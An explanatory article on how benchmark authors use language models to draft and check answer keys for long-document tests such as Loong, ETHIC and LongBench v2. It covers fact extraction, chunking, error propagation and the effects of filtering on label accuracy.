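# Using a language model to write and check benchmark answer keys for long documents

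## Why benchmark authors let a model write the answer key

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions that researchers use to compare AI systems. In benchmarks for language models (programs that produce text in reply to text), each question usually comes with a *label*, the answer that the benchmark treats as correct. The labels together make up the *answer key*. Researchers score a model by running it on every question and comparing its answers with the key. They don't check the answers against the underlying material, so when a label is wrong, every model that answered correctly loses a point.

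Long-document benchmarks attach a large text to each question, such as a novel, a code repository, or a stack of annual reports. *Leave No Document Behind* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents one such benchmark, Loong, whose questions come with about eleven documents on average. Answering one may require finding which of several companies reported the highest value for some figure, so a reader who skips one report can get the answer wrong.

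### What it costs people to read

Benchmark authors measure document length in tokens, the pieces into which a language model splits text. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* equates one token to about four characters, or three-quarters of an English word, though counts differ between models and languages. A document of 100,000 tokens therefore has roughly 75,000 words. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. At that pace, reading the document once takes about five and a quarter hours, not counting the time needed to write questions or recheck passages.

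Wang and colleagues recruited three groups of bilingual experts, one each for finance, law and academic research, to check the labels in Loong. A model or a script had already produced these labels, but to check a question, the experts still had to search for the evidence in several documents totalling about 110,000 tokens.

The main alternative is a human-written key, and the cheapest way to get one is to hire readers who already know the text. In *One Thousand and One Pairs*, Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) paid readers of recent novels to write 1,001 pairs of true and false claims for a benchmark called NoCha, at a total cost of $3,330. In *NovelQA*, Wang, Ning and colleagues (2024) got 2,305 questions for about $3,500, mostly from literature students who had picked novels they knew. The books in NoCha average 98,587 words, which take more than six hours to read, but the budget didn't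 have to cover that time because the readers had already read them. This method is harder to use for documents that few people read in their free time, such as a set of eleven quarterly reports.

For *LongBench v2*, Bai, Tu and colleagues (2024) wanted a wider range of material, including legal documents, code and financial reports. They hired 97 annotators, all with a bachelor's degree or studying for one. Each annotator uploaded documents they had personally read or used, then wrote a question with four options, a label and the supporting evidence. Three language models answered the question first, and if all three were correct, it went back as too easy. Then one of 24 human reviewers answered it, compared their choice with the label and judged whether the label was correct. Annotators earned nothing for a question until it had passed. The 503 finished questions took more than two months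 and cost 100,000 Chinese yuan, about 200 yuan each.

Recent benchmarks still take many hours to build by hand. *CL-bench* (2026) needed about 20 hours of expert effort for each text and its tasks, and *CL-bench Life* (2026) needed about 13, though both figures include preparing the text. For *DocScope* (2026), which also records the pages and passages that support each answer, 13 trained annotators spent 260 hours on annotation alone.

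All this effort still leaves errors. *∞Bench* (2024), whose authors did their own labelling, concedes that the work can tire annotators and is "not completely free of error", even with at least two other people checking each label. LongBench v2's reviewers rejected 4% of submissions for a wrong answer. Bai and colleagues then checked 70 of the finished questions against the annotators' evidence and found two that were not fully correct, so they estimate an error rate of around 3%. With a sample that small, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 10%.

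In LongBench v2, reviewers answered only 53.7% of the questions correctly within 15 minutes, where blind guessing would give 25%. But the median text has 54,000 words, which takes nearly four hours to read, so the reviewers had to search for answers instead of reading the whole text. The procedure also sent back any question that a reviewer solved in under three minutes, which lowers the figure. The 53.7% therefore measures hurried searching on questions selected to be hard. Nobody measured how the same people would do with an afternoon for each question.

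### Drafting and checking

People did better than models at answering questions about long documents on at least one recent test. *AGORA* (2026) tests reasoning over archives of workplace documents, and on 40 of its questions people scored 82.5% and the best model 60.0%. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026) asks about nearly a century of US Treasury bulletins, about 89,000 pages in all. AI agents (models that can search files and use other software) averaged 34.1% on it, and none got above 50%. Stronger models have come out since both tests, so the gap in AGORA may well have narrowed.

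AGORA has a second result that matters more for answer keys. After the test, the same people worked through all 40 questions again, this time with the reference reasoning in front of them, and they confirmed every label, including those for the seven questions they had got wrong. Following a known route to an answer is much easier than finding the route. (It is also easier to agree with an answer that is already on the page, and a check of this kind cannot separate the two.)

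The practical reason to let a model write the key is that it saves people time on long documents. *Beyond Human Annotation* (Ying, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how researchers produce training data for document-reading systems, describes automated labelling as shifting the human task from "creation" to "verification". In *LongBench Pro*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) timed both approaches. The hours people needed on their own rose steeply with document length, while the hours they needed to check and correct a model's draft rose slowly.

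Checking still takes time and money. *Event-Centric Human Value Understanding in News-Domain Texts* (2026) reports about $3,200 in model fees and 455 hours of human checking, part of it paid, at about $2,500, and the rest done by volunteers. The checkers looked only at cases that the automatic stages had not confidently resolved, and they were working with news texts, not documents of 100,000 tokens.

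Model-written tests are older than Loong. In *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* (2023), for example, language models wrote test scenarios and crowdworkers rated the scenarios' quality.

### The steps from documents to answer key

Loong went through most of the steps that later projects use, in roughly this order:

1. People collect the documents. The Loong team gathered 574 financial reports, 629 court judgments and 764 academic papers, most of them from 2024, since a tested model is less likely to have met recent documents in its training. They then converted everything to plain text.
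2. The *annotator model*, the language model that produces the labels, extracts facts. It may fill in a *fact table*, which holds the values for a fixed list of attributes, such as revenue or net profit, and stands in for the full text from then on. In Loong, GPT-4o did this for the financial reports.
3. The annotator model, or a simple script with question templates, turns the extracted facts into questions and labels.
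4. The annotator model has to reproduce the passage that supports each label. This is *evidence recall*. In practice it can happen together with the labelling, because one prompt can ask for the label and the passage at once.
5. In a second pass, the annotator model re-reads the original text and corrects its own labels. This is *self-review*, or "self-check" in Loong's vocabulary.
6. People check what is left and throw out bad questions. Loong went from a pool of 2,814 questions to a final 1,600, although part of that cut served to balance document lengths, task types and languages.

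Errors in the early steps of this chain easily carry through to the later ones. Suppose the annotator model copies a revenue of 4.8 million into the fact table as 8.4 million. Step 3 may then rank the wrong company first, and checking the label against the fact table won't reveal the error because the two will agree. Catching it requires going back to the report, which is the slow work the fact table was meant to avoid.

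### Three roles for a model, and two kinds of error

A language model can have three roles in a benchmark. It can be the annotator model, a *tested model* whose answers researchers score against the key, or a *judge model* that decides whether a tested model's answer matches the label when the wording differs. LongBench v2 needs no judge because its answers are multiple-choice letters, which a program can compare. Free-text answers are harder to compare, so many benchmarks use a judge model for them.

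Nothing prevents one model from writing the answer key, taking the test, and judging the answers. In Loong, which came close to this, GPT-4o wrote labels and finished second overall among the tested models, and the judge was GPT-4, an earlier model from the same company. Both models are long out of date, but the overlap between models that write answers and models that are tested continues. The five models that drafted questions and answers for LongBench Pro, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also among the 46 models that Chen and colleagues tested. However, they had experts verify the drafts, and they scored answers with fixed formulas instead of a judge model.

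Even answer keys written by people can involve models. About 30% of NoCha's pairs contain one claim written by a model, GPT-4 wrote the incorrect options for NovelQA's multiple-choice version, and LongBench v2 used GPT-4o-mini to filter questions by difficulty and also tested it. None of these benchmarks relied on a model alone for the correct answers.

The overlap of roles matters because of the kind of error it can produce. *Random error* has no pattern. Suppose tired annotators write down a wrong figure in 40 of 1,000 labels, at random. A model that answers every question correctly scores 96%, and every weaker model also loses about 4% of its correct answers. All the scores are slightly too low, but the models mostly stay in the same order, and chance affects that order less as the number of questions grows.

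*Systematic error* skews results in a predictable direction. Suppose the annotator model overlooks footnotes, and 100 of the 1,000 correct answers depend on one. Model A reads the footnotes and gets all 1,000 questions right. Model B overlooks them as the annotator model did, but makes no other mistakes. A scores 90% against this key, and B scores 100%. Adding ten thousand questions written the same way would not help A. If B is the annotator model, its undeserved lead reflects *self-bias*, the amount by which a benchmark overrates the model that produced it.

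Many long-document questions ask for a list, so an answer can be partly right. For example, if the loss-making companies in a bundle of reports are A, B, C, D and E, a model might answer A, B, C and F.

- *Precision* is the share of the listed items that are correct: 3 of 4, or 0.75.
- *Recall* is the share of the correct items that made it onto the list: 3 of 5, or 0.60.
- *F1* combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), here 0.90 ÷ 1.35, or about 0.67. It is high only when both are high.

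The same measures apply to a label, which can also include wrong items or omit correct ones. In LongBench Pro's comparison, people working alone tended to leave items out, which lowers recall, while models working alone tended to invent them, which lowers precision. When a label omits a correct item, a tested model that finds it loses points. If the label lists only A, B and C, a model that correctly names all five companies gets a recall of 1 but a precision of 3 in 5, for an F1 of 0.75, because the two companies missing from the label are counted as mistakes.

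## Extracting facts from documents too long to label in one pass

An annotator model labeling a 100,000-token document in a single pass would have the same trouble with length as the models that later take the test. *ATOM* (2025) gave five models increasingly long inputs, made by joining paragraphs, and measured the share of facts each one extracted. The share fell with length for four of them. The fifth, Claude Sonnet 4, stayed steady on plain statements of fact, but it also got worse when it had to turn them into structured records with dates.

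When a document is too long to label in one pass, benchmark authors give the annotator model a smaller task. Where they can, they take the answer from an existing record, so no model has to judge anything.

### Loong's fact table, court files and citation records

Loong has 1,600 questions, and the 700 about financial reports rely most on a model to read the documents. Wang and colleagues first chose by hand hundreds of attributes that cover the important contents of a report, such as total non-current assets or the number of shares outstanding. GPT-4o then filled in the values, and the team worked from the resulting table. Someone can label the question "Which company has the highest total non-current assets?" just by sorting a column.

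A single document in Loong has around 10,000 tokens, so if GPT-4o read the reports one at a time, its input was about a tenth as long as a tested model's. However, questions based on the table can cover only the attributes on the list. If nobody listed pending lawsuits, for example, the table can't be used to write questions about them.

Wang and colleagues give no accuracy figure for the extracted values. The closest recent measurement is in *LEDGER* (2026), which tested open-weight models (downloadable by anyone) on complete annual reports of about 100,000 tokens. When asked for one figure at a time, the best of four models, Qwen3.6-27B, reached a recall of 91.4% and a precision of 93.5%. The runner-up, Ministral, had a recall of 87.9% on single figures, but this fell to 41.4% when it was asked for many values at once, and it made up many of the entries. Nemotron systematically got the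 scale of the units wrong, which cut its recall to 15.0%.

Ministral's drop is a warning for anyone filling in a table with hundreds of attributes, because it suggests asking for a few at a time. *Every Edge Needs a Quote* (2026) points the same way. Its extraction model had to quote a passage for each relation it reported between two organisations or products. When it reported one relation per call, 6 in 100 quotations were spliced together from separate bits of text, and when it reported four to seven, 15 in 100 were. (Passages with more relations in them may also simply be harder to quote.)

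The other two parts of Loong relied much less on GPT-4o. For the 500 legal questions, Wang and colleagues downloaded judgments from China Judge Online, an official website that sorts them by type of case and cause of action. The label for a question like "Which of these judgments concerns a crime of endangering public security?" can come from those categories. The researchers also used a set of rules to split each judgment into a statement of facts and a verdict. For some questions, the tested model has to match the facts to the verdict. Since both came from the same file, the label is certain as long as the split was clean.

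For the 400 questions about academic papers, the team got citations and references from Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers. Scripts then used the papers' bibliography files to find chains in which each paper cites the one before it. These records can be incomplete, but they avoid the omissions that occur when a model misses part of a long text.

More than half of Loong's questions are in domains where the answer could mostly be looked up. GPT-4o did write some questions and answers freely, but Wang and colleagues don't say how many in each domain. Even so, a low error rate for Loong as a whole would be weak evidence that GPT-4o reads financial reports well.

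### ETHIC's chunks

A fact table works when most of the text is irrelevant to the question. For *ETHIC*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2024) wanted questions for which nearly all of the text matters. They had GPT-4o judge whether each part of a text was needed to answer a question. It judged 14.4% of the text necessary in Loong and 91.0% in *ETHIC*.

One of ETHIC's tasks is to list everything of a certain kind: every character name in a novel, every person named in a UK parliamentary debate, every count of people in a set of medical abstracts, or every number that forms part of a legal citation in a set of court cases. To label it, Lee and colleagues did the following:

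1. They split each text into chunks of up to 1,024 tokens, or roughly 770 words.
2. They gave GPT-4o one chunk at a time, with the same instruction that tested models later receive along with the whole text.
3. They merged the lists from all the chunks and removed duplicates.

They also tried having GPT-4o review its answers, but dropped this because it often rejected correct ones.

To check the labels, they compared GPT-4o's lists with human labels on 100 chunks from each domain. They also ran GPT-4o as a tested model on the whole texts. The F1 scores, in percent, were:

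| Domain | Average length in tokens | Chunk labels against human labels | Whole text against the merged key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 76,812 | 96.5 | 54.4 |
| Debates | 28,524 | 99.0 | 69.6 |
| Medicine | 29,037 | 96.8 | 44.4 |
| Law | 59,938 | 95.2 | 11.7 |

A model can label a test that it would fail because it labels the novel one chunk at a time. A 770-word chunk contains only a few names, which the model can list in one line. With the whole novel, it has to search 77,000 tokens, keep track of which names it has already listed, and write a much longer answer that stays coherent.

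The length of the answer seems to have caused much of the trouble. Lee and colleagues measured how repetitive each model's output was, as one minus the share of short word sequences that were distinct. On the listing task, GPT-4o's repetition was 90.9%, compared with 27.9% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored best. They didn't test the difficulty of reading a long text separately from the difficulty of writing a long list, so the table doesn't show that GPT-4o was unable to find the names. The distinction hardly matters for labelling, because chunking shortens both the input and the output.

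Some of ETHIC's other labels don't need this technique. In one task, the tested model has to put shuffled summaries of the chunks in order. GPT-4o wrote the summaries, but the correct order is the original order of the chunks. In another, the model has to pick out the medical abstracts that a particular review used, and the label comes from the review's records.

### Does the gap still exist?

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and no one appears to have published a repeat of the chunk comparison on models from 2025 or 2026. *ExtractBench* (2026) offers indirect evidence from a test of systems that extract structured records from business documents. On long documents, commercial vision-language models, which read page images as well as text, scored below 40%, mainly because they left out records. *ExtractBench* attributes this to systems that can't get through a long document in one pass and stop early.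 But Claude Code, an agent running Opus 4.8, scored 88.1% on long documents, close to its score on short ones.

*You don't need long context* (2026) tested two models on Loong, both with the full documents in their input and as agents that read only the relevant parts. Both models got higher average scores and more perfect answers when they read selectively. Reading in pieces still helped in 2026, but a tested model can now do its own chunking, so the annotator model no longer has an advantage just because someone split the text for it.

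### How far the chunk figures reach

Lee and colleagues had people check only 100 of the at least 7,500 chunks in ETHIC's 100 books. More importantly, nobody checked the merged lists that the benchmark scores models against. In law, even Gemini 1.5 Pro scored only 39.5 on the whole text. That may be because long lists of citation numbers really are that hard, or because the merged lists contain many mistakes, and we can't tell which from the chunk scores.

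It's also unclear whether the people saw GPT-4o's labels before giving their own. The main text of the paper describes a manual review of "chunk-label pairs", which suggests they did, but the appendix describes a comparison with "human-labeled data", which suggests they labelled the chunks separately. If they did see GPT-4o's labels first, they could easily have missed names that GPT-4o had also missed, and the true agreement would be lower than the table suggests.

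### What merging does to the errors

Suppose a novel has 76,800 tokens, which makes at least 75 chunks. Of its 60 character names, 20 occur in only one chunk and the other 40 occur repeatedly. An average chunk contains eight names, so the correct lists for 75 chunks would have 600 entries in total. Suppose also that the annotator model misses 5% of these entries and, once every 20 chunks, adds a name that doesn't belong, such as a place mistaken for a person.

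Before merging, the chunk lists are missing 30 entries and contain about four false ones. Their F1 is about 97%, close to the 96.5% that Lee and colleagues measured for books.

Merging the lists from each chunk restores most of the missed names. If a name occurs in 14 chunks, the model would have to miss it 14 times to leave it out of the final list. Only the 20 names that occur in a single chunk are at real risk, and a 5% miss rate would lose one of them. But a false name gets into the final list if it appears even once, so all four stay, assuming they are different. The merged list has 59 correct names, one omission and about four false names.

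The merged list's F1 is about 0.96, almost unchanged, but most of its errors are now additions. A tested model that lists exactly the right 60 names will also score about 0.96, and it will lose most of the remaining 0.04 or so for leaving out four names that don't belong to anyone in the book.

It would be better to have a person check the names that GPT-4o found in only one chunk than to discard them. Discarding them would remove most of the false names, but also every minor character who appears in only one chunk. In this example, the person would have only 23 names to check, each with a short passage to read.

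The example optimistically assumes that the model's mistakes are independent. If the model mistakes the name of a character called Grace for the ordinary word, it may well do so in every chunk, and then merging can't correct the error. For lists of numbers, mistakes matter slightly less than the example suggests, because a spurious 12 does no harm if another chunk contains a genuine 12.

### What chunking loses

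Merging was easy in ETHIC because Lee and colleagues designed the answers to be merged. They asked for single words, without titles, and had full names split into their parts. If a novel calls the same woman Elizabeth and Lizzy, both words belong in the list, and nobody has to work out that they refer to one person. A question about how many women attend the ball would require matching the names to people.

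Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, give a way of separating the losses. They take the score that a chunked procedure achieves, as a share of the ideal score, and split it into three factors:

share kept = task × merging × model

The task factor is the share of the ideal score that the best available merging step could achieve if every chunk result were perfect. The merging factor is the fraction of that share the actual merging step achieves, and the model factor accounts for mistakes made within the chunks. If the three factors are 0.95, 0.98 and 0.90, their product is about 84% of the ideal score. For a list of names, the task and merging factors are close to 1 because a program can combine the lists exactly. For other questions the task factor can be much lower, and a better annotator model won't raise it.

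When a document is split into chunks, the model sometimes needs a different instruction for each chunk than for the whole text. One of Xu and colleagues' tasks is to find the second-smallest number in a long text. Suppose one chunk contains 3 and 9 and another contains 5 and 12. The answer is 5, but if the model reports the second-smallest number in each chunk, it returns 9 and 12 and omits the 5. It has to report the two smallest numbers from every chunk.

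Xu and colleagues also prove that chunking must outperform a single pass beyond a certain document length, provided that a single model's losses grow faster than linearly with length and the losses per chunk stay bounded. The first condition is an assumption about models, but it fit most of those they tested, including GPT-4o, whose accuracy at looking up values dropped quickly beyond some tens of thousands of tokens. For newer models, chunking presumably becomes better only at greater lengths.

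Some information is hard to recover whatever the instruction:

- **Pronouns.** A chunk may begin with "He refused to sign", with the man's name in the chunk before. This does no harm to a list of names, but it ruins a label for "Who refused to sign?"
- **Aliases.** A loan contract may mention both "Bank of America, N.A." and "Bank of America". A program that removes only exact duplicates will count two banks.
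- **Figures restated later.** A report may give a profit of 12 million in one place and correct it to 11 million in a note 60 pages on. Both chunk labels are faithful to their chunks, but only one can be the answer.
- **Facts that span chunks.** One passage describes a place and another describes what happened there, without naming it.

*Beyond Chunk-Local Extraction* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the last kind from the novel *Voodoo Planet*. A model had extracted facts from the book chunk by chunk to build a *knowledge graph*, which stores them as triples such as (Tau, defeated, Lumbrilo). The triples about this fight were correct, but none recorded that it took place in a swamp, because the model would have had to read two passages together to work that out.

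Zhang and colleagues then trained a small network to find parts of a graph that looked incomplete, and had a language model re-read the passages behind them. For 50 books, this added 8,707 triples to the original 103,148, an increase of about 8%. This is only a rough guide to how much chunking had missed, because the second pass had a fixed budget and left some gaps unexamined, and because some of the new triples may be facts that the first pass missed within a single chunk.

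Giving a model only the relevant passages can also make questions harder to answer. *KG-QAGen* (2025), a benchmark built on loan contracts, compared a model's answers when it got the whole contract and when it got only the passages containing the answer. On easy look-up questions, the model scored higher with the passages alone, with an F1 of 0.91 against 0.85. On medium-difficulty questions, it scored higher with the whole contract, at 0.69 against 0.63. However, a judge model rating answers to the same medium questions from 1 to 5 gave slightly higher scores to those based on passages alone, at 4.05 against 3.90. These results are weak evidence that the surrounding text helps on medium questions, and stronger evidence that it hurts on easy look-ups.

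Labelling from short excerpts is still common. For *MGAL* (2026), GPT-4 wrote questions and answers from paragraphs in the beginning, middle and end of United Nations reports, and people verified every pair. Their check should catch answers the paragraph doesn't support, but they would have to look beyond the paragraph to catch a figure that the report corrects elsewhere.

### Going through summaries

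The annotator model can also shorten the document first and work from the short version, instead of merging many small labels. Pham, Chang and Iyyer (2025) did this in *CLIPPER* with 479 novels averaging about 90,000 tokens. They needed pairs of true and false claims about each book, mostly for training, though they kept 1,000 pairs as a test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced each book to a chapter-by-chapter outline of about 8,700 tokens, and GPT-4o wrote a summary of a few paragraphs. Claude then wrote claims from the outlines and summaries, each with an explanation that cites the chapters it is based on.

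For comparison, Pham and colleagues also gave Claude the full text of the books and asked for claims directly. They checked a sample from each method by hand:

| Fault | Claims from the full text (52) | Claims from outlines (66) |
|---|---|---|
| Claim wrong, or true/false pair invalid | 11.5% | 9.1% |
| Explanation cites the wrong chapters | 28.9% | 4.6% |
| Duplicate of another claim | 17.3% | 3.0% |
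| Wording gives away where to look | 15.4% | 0.0% |
| No fault | 26.9% | 83.3% |

For an answer key, the first row matters most, and there the two methods are practically equal, since both percentages represent six invalid claims. For training material, outlines are probably a huge improvement, as the last row suggests. They greatly helped Claude find the right chapter and avoid repeating itself, but these samples are too small to show that they made the labels more accurate.

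Pham and colleagues used GPT-4o to filter out unsupported claims, but it compared them with the outline, not the book, so it couldn't detect a mistake in the outline. Claude had got only 40.3% of the pairs right on NoCha, the human-written benchmark of the same kind, so they didn't ask it to check claims against the full text.

Outlines also affect which questions a test includes. A model that Pham and colleagues trained on their claims got 76% of the pairs right on their own test but only 32% on NoCha. They think this is because readers ask about small details that an outline tends to leave out. If so, a key written from summaries can be entirely accurate and still make a test too easy, because it covers only the events that a model included in those summaries.

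### Going through knowledge graphs

A graph keeps more detail than a summary, and a program can compute answers from it. *KG-QAGen* is sometimes a useful example of this approach, but it isn't evidence about annotator models, because people did the extraction. They marked the organisations, people, roles and places in 170 loan contracts, averaging about 84,000 tokens, and cleaned up the annotations in two more passes. Queries to the resulting graph produced 20,139 labelled questions. *KG-QAGen* reports no error rate for them.

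*RARE* (2025) leaves the extraction to a model. GPT-4.1 read a few consecutive passages at a time, each about 600 tokens long, and had to return triples that connect them, along with the source sentence for each triple. Reading neighbouring passages together should recover some of the facts that span chunks, but not those whose two halves are 50 pages apart.

Where researchers have measured the errors in model-built graphs, they mostly found that facts were missing. For *Knowledge-to-Verification* (2026), two PhD students compared 200 entities and 200 relations from such a graph with the chunks they came from, and found 97.0% and 95.5% of them consistent with the text. A separate evaluation put completeness at only 0.669 for entities and 0.725 for relations. The students' check couldn't have revealed this, because they started from what was in the graph. (The separate evaluation also gave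 a precision of only 0.721 for entities, so it evidently applied a stricter standard than the students did.)

Choi, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *SocraticKG*, started from the text instead. They used 100 articles, each with 15 verified facts. An annotator model turned each article into a graph of triples, and a judge model decided how many of the facts it could recover from the graph. When the annotator extracted triples directly from the article, the judge recovered 78.1% of the facts with GPT-4o as annotator and 86.8% with Claude Sonnet 4. When the annotator first wrote questions and answers about the article (who, what, when, where, why and how) and extracted triples from those, the figures rose to 89.3% and 96.3%. Some of the remaining loss may come from the search that fetched the relevant part of the graph for the judge. But even on single articles, which have none of the problems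 of a 100,000-token document, direct extraction with Claude Sonnet 4 lost about one fact in eight.

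## Turning extracted facts into questions and answers

Wang and colleagues turned Loong's extracted facts into questions in two ways. For some questions, they wrote templates and used rules to fill in the gaps and work out the answers. For others, they gave GPT-4o the facts from several documents and one of four task descriptions, and it wrote the question and the answer.

### Templates and free generation

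With a template, a program gets the answer by sorting a column, finding its largest value or counting the rows that meet a condition. It does this without mistakes, so the answer is wrong only if a value in the fact table is wrong or the template doesn't fit the data. For example, "Which company has the highest revenue?" has no single answer if two companies tie. The question is also misleading if one report covers a year and another a quarter, and Loong's collection has both kinds.

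Free generation suits questions that are hard to write rules for. One question in Loong asks for the trend in a company's share capital from 2021 to 2024, and its label is a sentence describing a steady rise and giving all four figures. A template would need a different sentence for each kind of trend. But a model that writes the answer also has to compare the figures, and it can take the right ones from the table and still put them in the wrong order. Many of these errors are easy to catch, because a program can recompute the answer from the table whenever the question only requires sorting, filtering or counting. Wang and colleagues don't list recomputation among their checks.

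A model can also mix its general knowledge into a label. Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, had the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b write questions and answers from textbook passages. They checked 120 pairs by hand and found nine faulty ones, or 7.5%. One question was about the protective film on stainless steel. The textbook said only that chromium forms "an oxide layer", but the label said "chromium oxide". The label is chemically correct, but the answer was supposed to come from the text, so a tested model that kept to the text could be marked wrong. More capable annotator models don't necessarily avoid this problem. OpenAI's o4-mini kept to the source less closely than some weaker models because it expanded on the passages from its own knowledge.

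### How one wrong value spreads

Suppose an annotator model extracts the revenues of five invented companies, in millions of dollars, and swaps two digits in the first:

| Company | Revenue in the report | Revenue in the fact table |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | 4.8 | **8.4** |
| Birch | 12.1 | 12.1 |
| Cedar | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Dogwood | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Elm | 9.3 | 9.3 |

Three templates of the kind Loong uses then give these labels:

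| Question | Correct answer | Label from the fact table |
|---|---|---|
| List the revenues in ascending order. | 4.8, 6.0, 7.5, 9.3, 12.1 | 6.0, 7.5, 8.4, 9.3, 12.1 |
| Which company has the highest revenue? | Birch | Birch |
| Group the companies into those with revenue below 8 million and those with 8 million or more. | Alder, Cedar, Dogwood; Birch, Elm | Cedar, Dogwood; Alder, Birch, Elm |

The list and the grouping are wrong, but the maximum is still right. The error also affects answers beyond these five companies if Alder's report appears in other questions. Loong has 700 questions about 574 financial reports, so at about eleven documents per question, the average report appears in roughly 13 questions.

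A list is right only if every value in it is right. If each extracted value has an independent 98% chance of being right, a list over 11 documents has a 0.98¹¹, or about 80%, chance of being right. At 95% per value, the chance is 57%. Wang and colleagues report how often a tested model gets a perfect score, and with a fifth of the lists wrong, an error-free model could get a perfect score on at most about 80% of these questions. This hardly mattered in 2024, when GPT-4o got a perfect score on only 9% of Loong's grouping questions, but it matters more as models approach that limit.

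The label for a maximum question is usually right even when some extracted values are wrong, because most errors don't change which company comes first. The label is right if the largest value is correct (98%) and no error lifts another company above it. If one error in ten is big enough to do that, each of the other ten companies has a 0.2% chance of wrongly taking first place, and the label is right about 96% of the time. This figure applies only to labels that give just the company's name. Loong's sample label for a maximum question also gives the amount, so even a small error in the largest value would make it wrong.

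Errors of scale are more dangerous because if the model reads thousands as millions in one report, that company will probably come first in every maximum question that includes it. Most of these questions in Loong are of the more fragile kinds, with 87 asking for ordered lists and 250 for groupings of companies, compared with 143 about maximums and minimums.

Extraction errors aren't independent. If a report gives both basic and diluted share counts, for example, a model may pick the wrong one in every document. In the extreme case, all 11 values in a list are right or wrong together, so 98% of the lists are entirely correct and 2% are entirely wrong. The answer key then has fewer wrong labels than it would with independent errors, but they are all biased in the same direction.

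### Filtering the pool

Both routes can produce more questions than a benchmark needs. Authors usually try to remove duplicate, ambiguous and easy questions, as well as those a model can answer without the document.

*YourBench* (Shashidhar, Fourier and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source tool that writes a test from any collection of documents. Several models write questions about the same chunks, so some questions repeat. The tool converts each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, groups questions with nearly the same numbers, and keeps one from each group. Each kept question is weighted in the final score in proportion to the size of its group.

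This grouping uses only the questions. If two models gave different answers to the same question, at least one label is probably wrong, but the tool discards that evidence along with the duplicate. If it keeps the wrong answer, the error counts several times. Template questions need a different method, because "Which company has the highest revenue?" and "Which company has the highest net profit?" are almost identical in wording but have unrelated answers. Comparing the attribute, the operation and the set of documents is safer.

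The direct way to find questions that don't need the document is to ask a few models to answer them without it. A model guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time, so it makes sense to discard a question only if several models get it right. Using recent documents also helps. Shashidhar and colleagues collected 7,368 documents, all published after 1 March 2025. For LongBench v2, Bai and colleagues replaced the names in their knowledge graphs so that models couldn't answer from memory. They also searched the web for the answers to 70 finished questions, for up to 15 minutes each, and found only three of the answers.

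**Ambiguous questions.** In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo write new questions for two existing reading tests. Three people answered each question, and it was kept only if at least two agreed. The 1,242 answers cost $1,744, even though the texts were short Wikipedia passages. Having people read 100,000 tokens per question would be far too expensive for most projects.

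It is cheaper to have a model do the screening. Gill and colleagues also did this at an earlier stage, generating eight questions per passage and keeping the first that passed a series of checks by the model. For one of the two tests, they refined the prompts until all 16 questions in a trial were valid, but in a larger sample only 88.7% were. A trial of 16 is too small to show the difference, since all 16 questions would be valid about one time in seven even if the true rate were 88.7%.

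The share of generated questions that need removing depends heavily on the model, the prompt and the standard. In *Enhancing Student Learning with LLM-Generated Retrieval Practice Questions* (2025), about two-thirds of the multiple-choice questions that a model wrote for data science courses did not meet the teachers' aims. Some had no correct option, some gave hints, and others were trivial. For YourBench, 20 annotators rated 2,000 questions that had already passed automatic filters and found about 85% valid. They judged whether each question was clear, sensible and answerable from the source and the cited passages, which isn't quite the same as confirming that the labelled answer is correct.

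Loong cut its questions from 2,814 to 1,600, partly to balance the set. Wang and colleagues don't report how many questions they dropped for each reason, so the cut is little evidence of how common errors were.

### Why hard questions have more wrong labels

Removing easy questions raises the share of wrong labels. Suppose 50 of 1,000 labels are wrong. Models miss 190 (20%) of the 950 correctly labelled questions. They also miss about 48 (95%) of the 50 wrongly labelled ones, because a correct answer doesn't match a wrong label. If only the missed questions are kept, about 48 of the remaining 238 labels are wrong, which raises the error rate from 5% to 20%.

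Better models make this worse. If a model misses only 5% of the correctly labelled questions, half of all the questions it misses have wrong labels. If it misses only 1%, more than four in five of the questions it misses have wrong labels. A benchmark author who uses a very strong model to find hard questions may mostly be finding mistakes in the answer key.

The filter in LongBench v2 is milder, because it kept any question that at least one of the three screening models got wrong. If a filter like this removed 40% of the correctly labelled questions and none of the mislabelled ones, an error rate of 5% would rise to 8%. The human review that followed is probably why the finished benchmark's estimated error rate is only around 3%.

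The payment rules made that review especially important. Annotators earned an extra 50 yuan for a question if at least two of the three models got it wrong and the reviewer couldn't solve it within ten minutes. A wrong label makes both outcomes more likely, so the only safeguard against wrong labels was the reviewer's judgment after seeing the label and the evidence. Some questions may also have looked hard because Bai and colleagues cut out the middle of texts that were too long for the screening models, which could have removed the evidence.

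LongBench Pro defines difficulty entirely by which models fail, and a question is "Extreme" if at most one of five leading models answered it correctly. Chen and colleagues audited 300 questions and found that 97.3% of the labels were fully correct, but they don't break this down by difficulty. Their scores for each level imply that roughly 440 of the 1,500 questions are Extreme. If the audit is representative, about 40 labels in the whole benchmark are wrong. In the worst case, all of them are for Extreme questions, and about 9% of the Extreme labels are wrong.

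The scores on the Extreme questions could reflect hard questions, errors in the answer key, or both. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 50.8 out of 100 on these questions, but even with three attempts it answered only 10.7% of them fully correctly. Hard questions would produce this pattern, and the definition of "Extreme" guarantees some of it. Labels with one item missing or one too many would also produce it, because a correct list would then earn partial credit but never full marks. The errors in Chen and colleagues' audit may well be of this kind, since they describe them as minor deviations. An audit of the Extreme questions alone would show whether label errors contribute to the low scores.

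### Are model-written questions easier?

A test can be too easy even if its answer key is entirely correct. Chen and colleagues had experts compare ways of making questions from 50 documents. The questions that models produced alone scored relatively low on difficulty, which the researchers attribute to the lack of human filtering.

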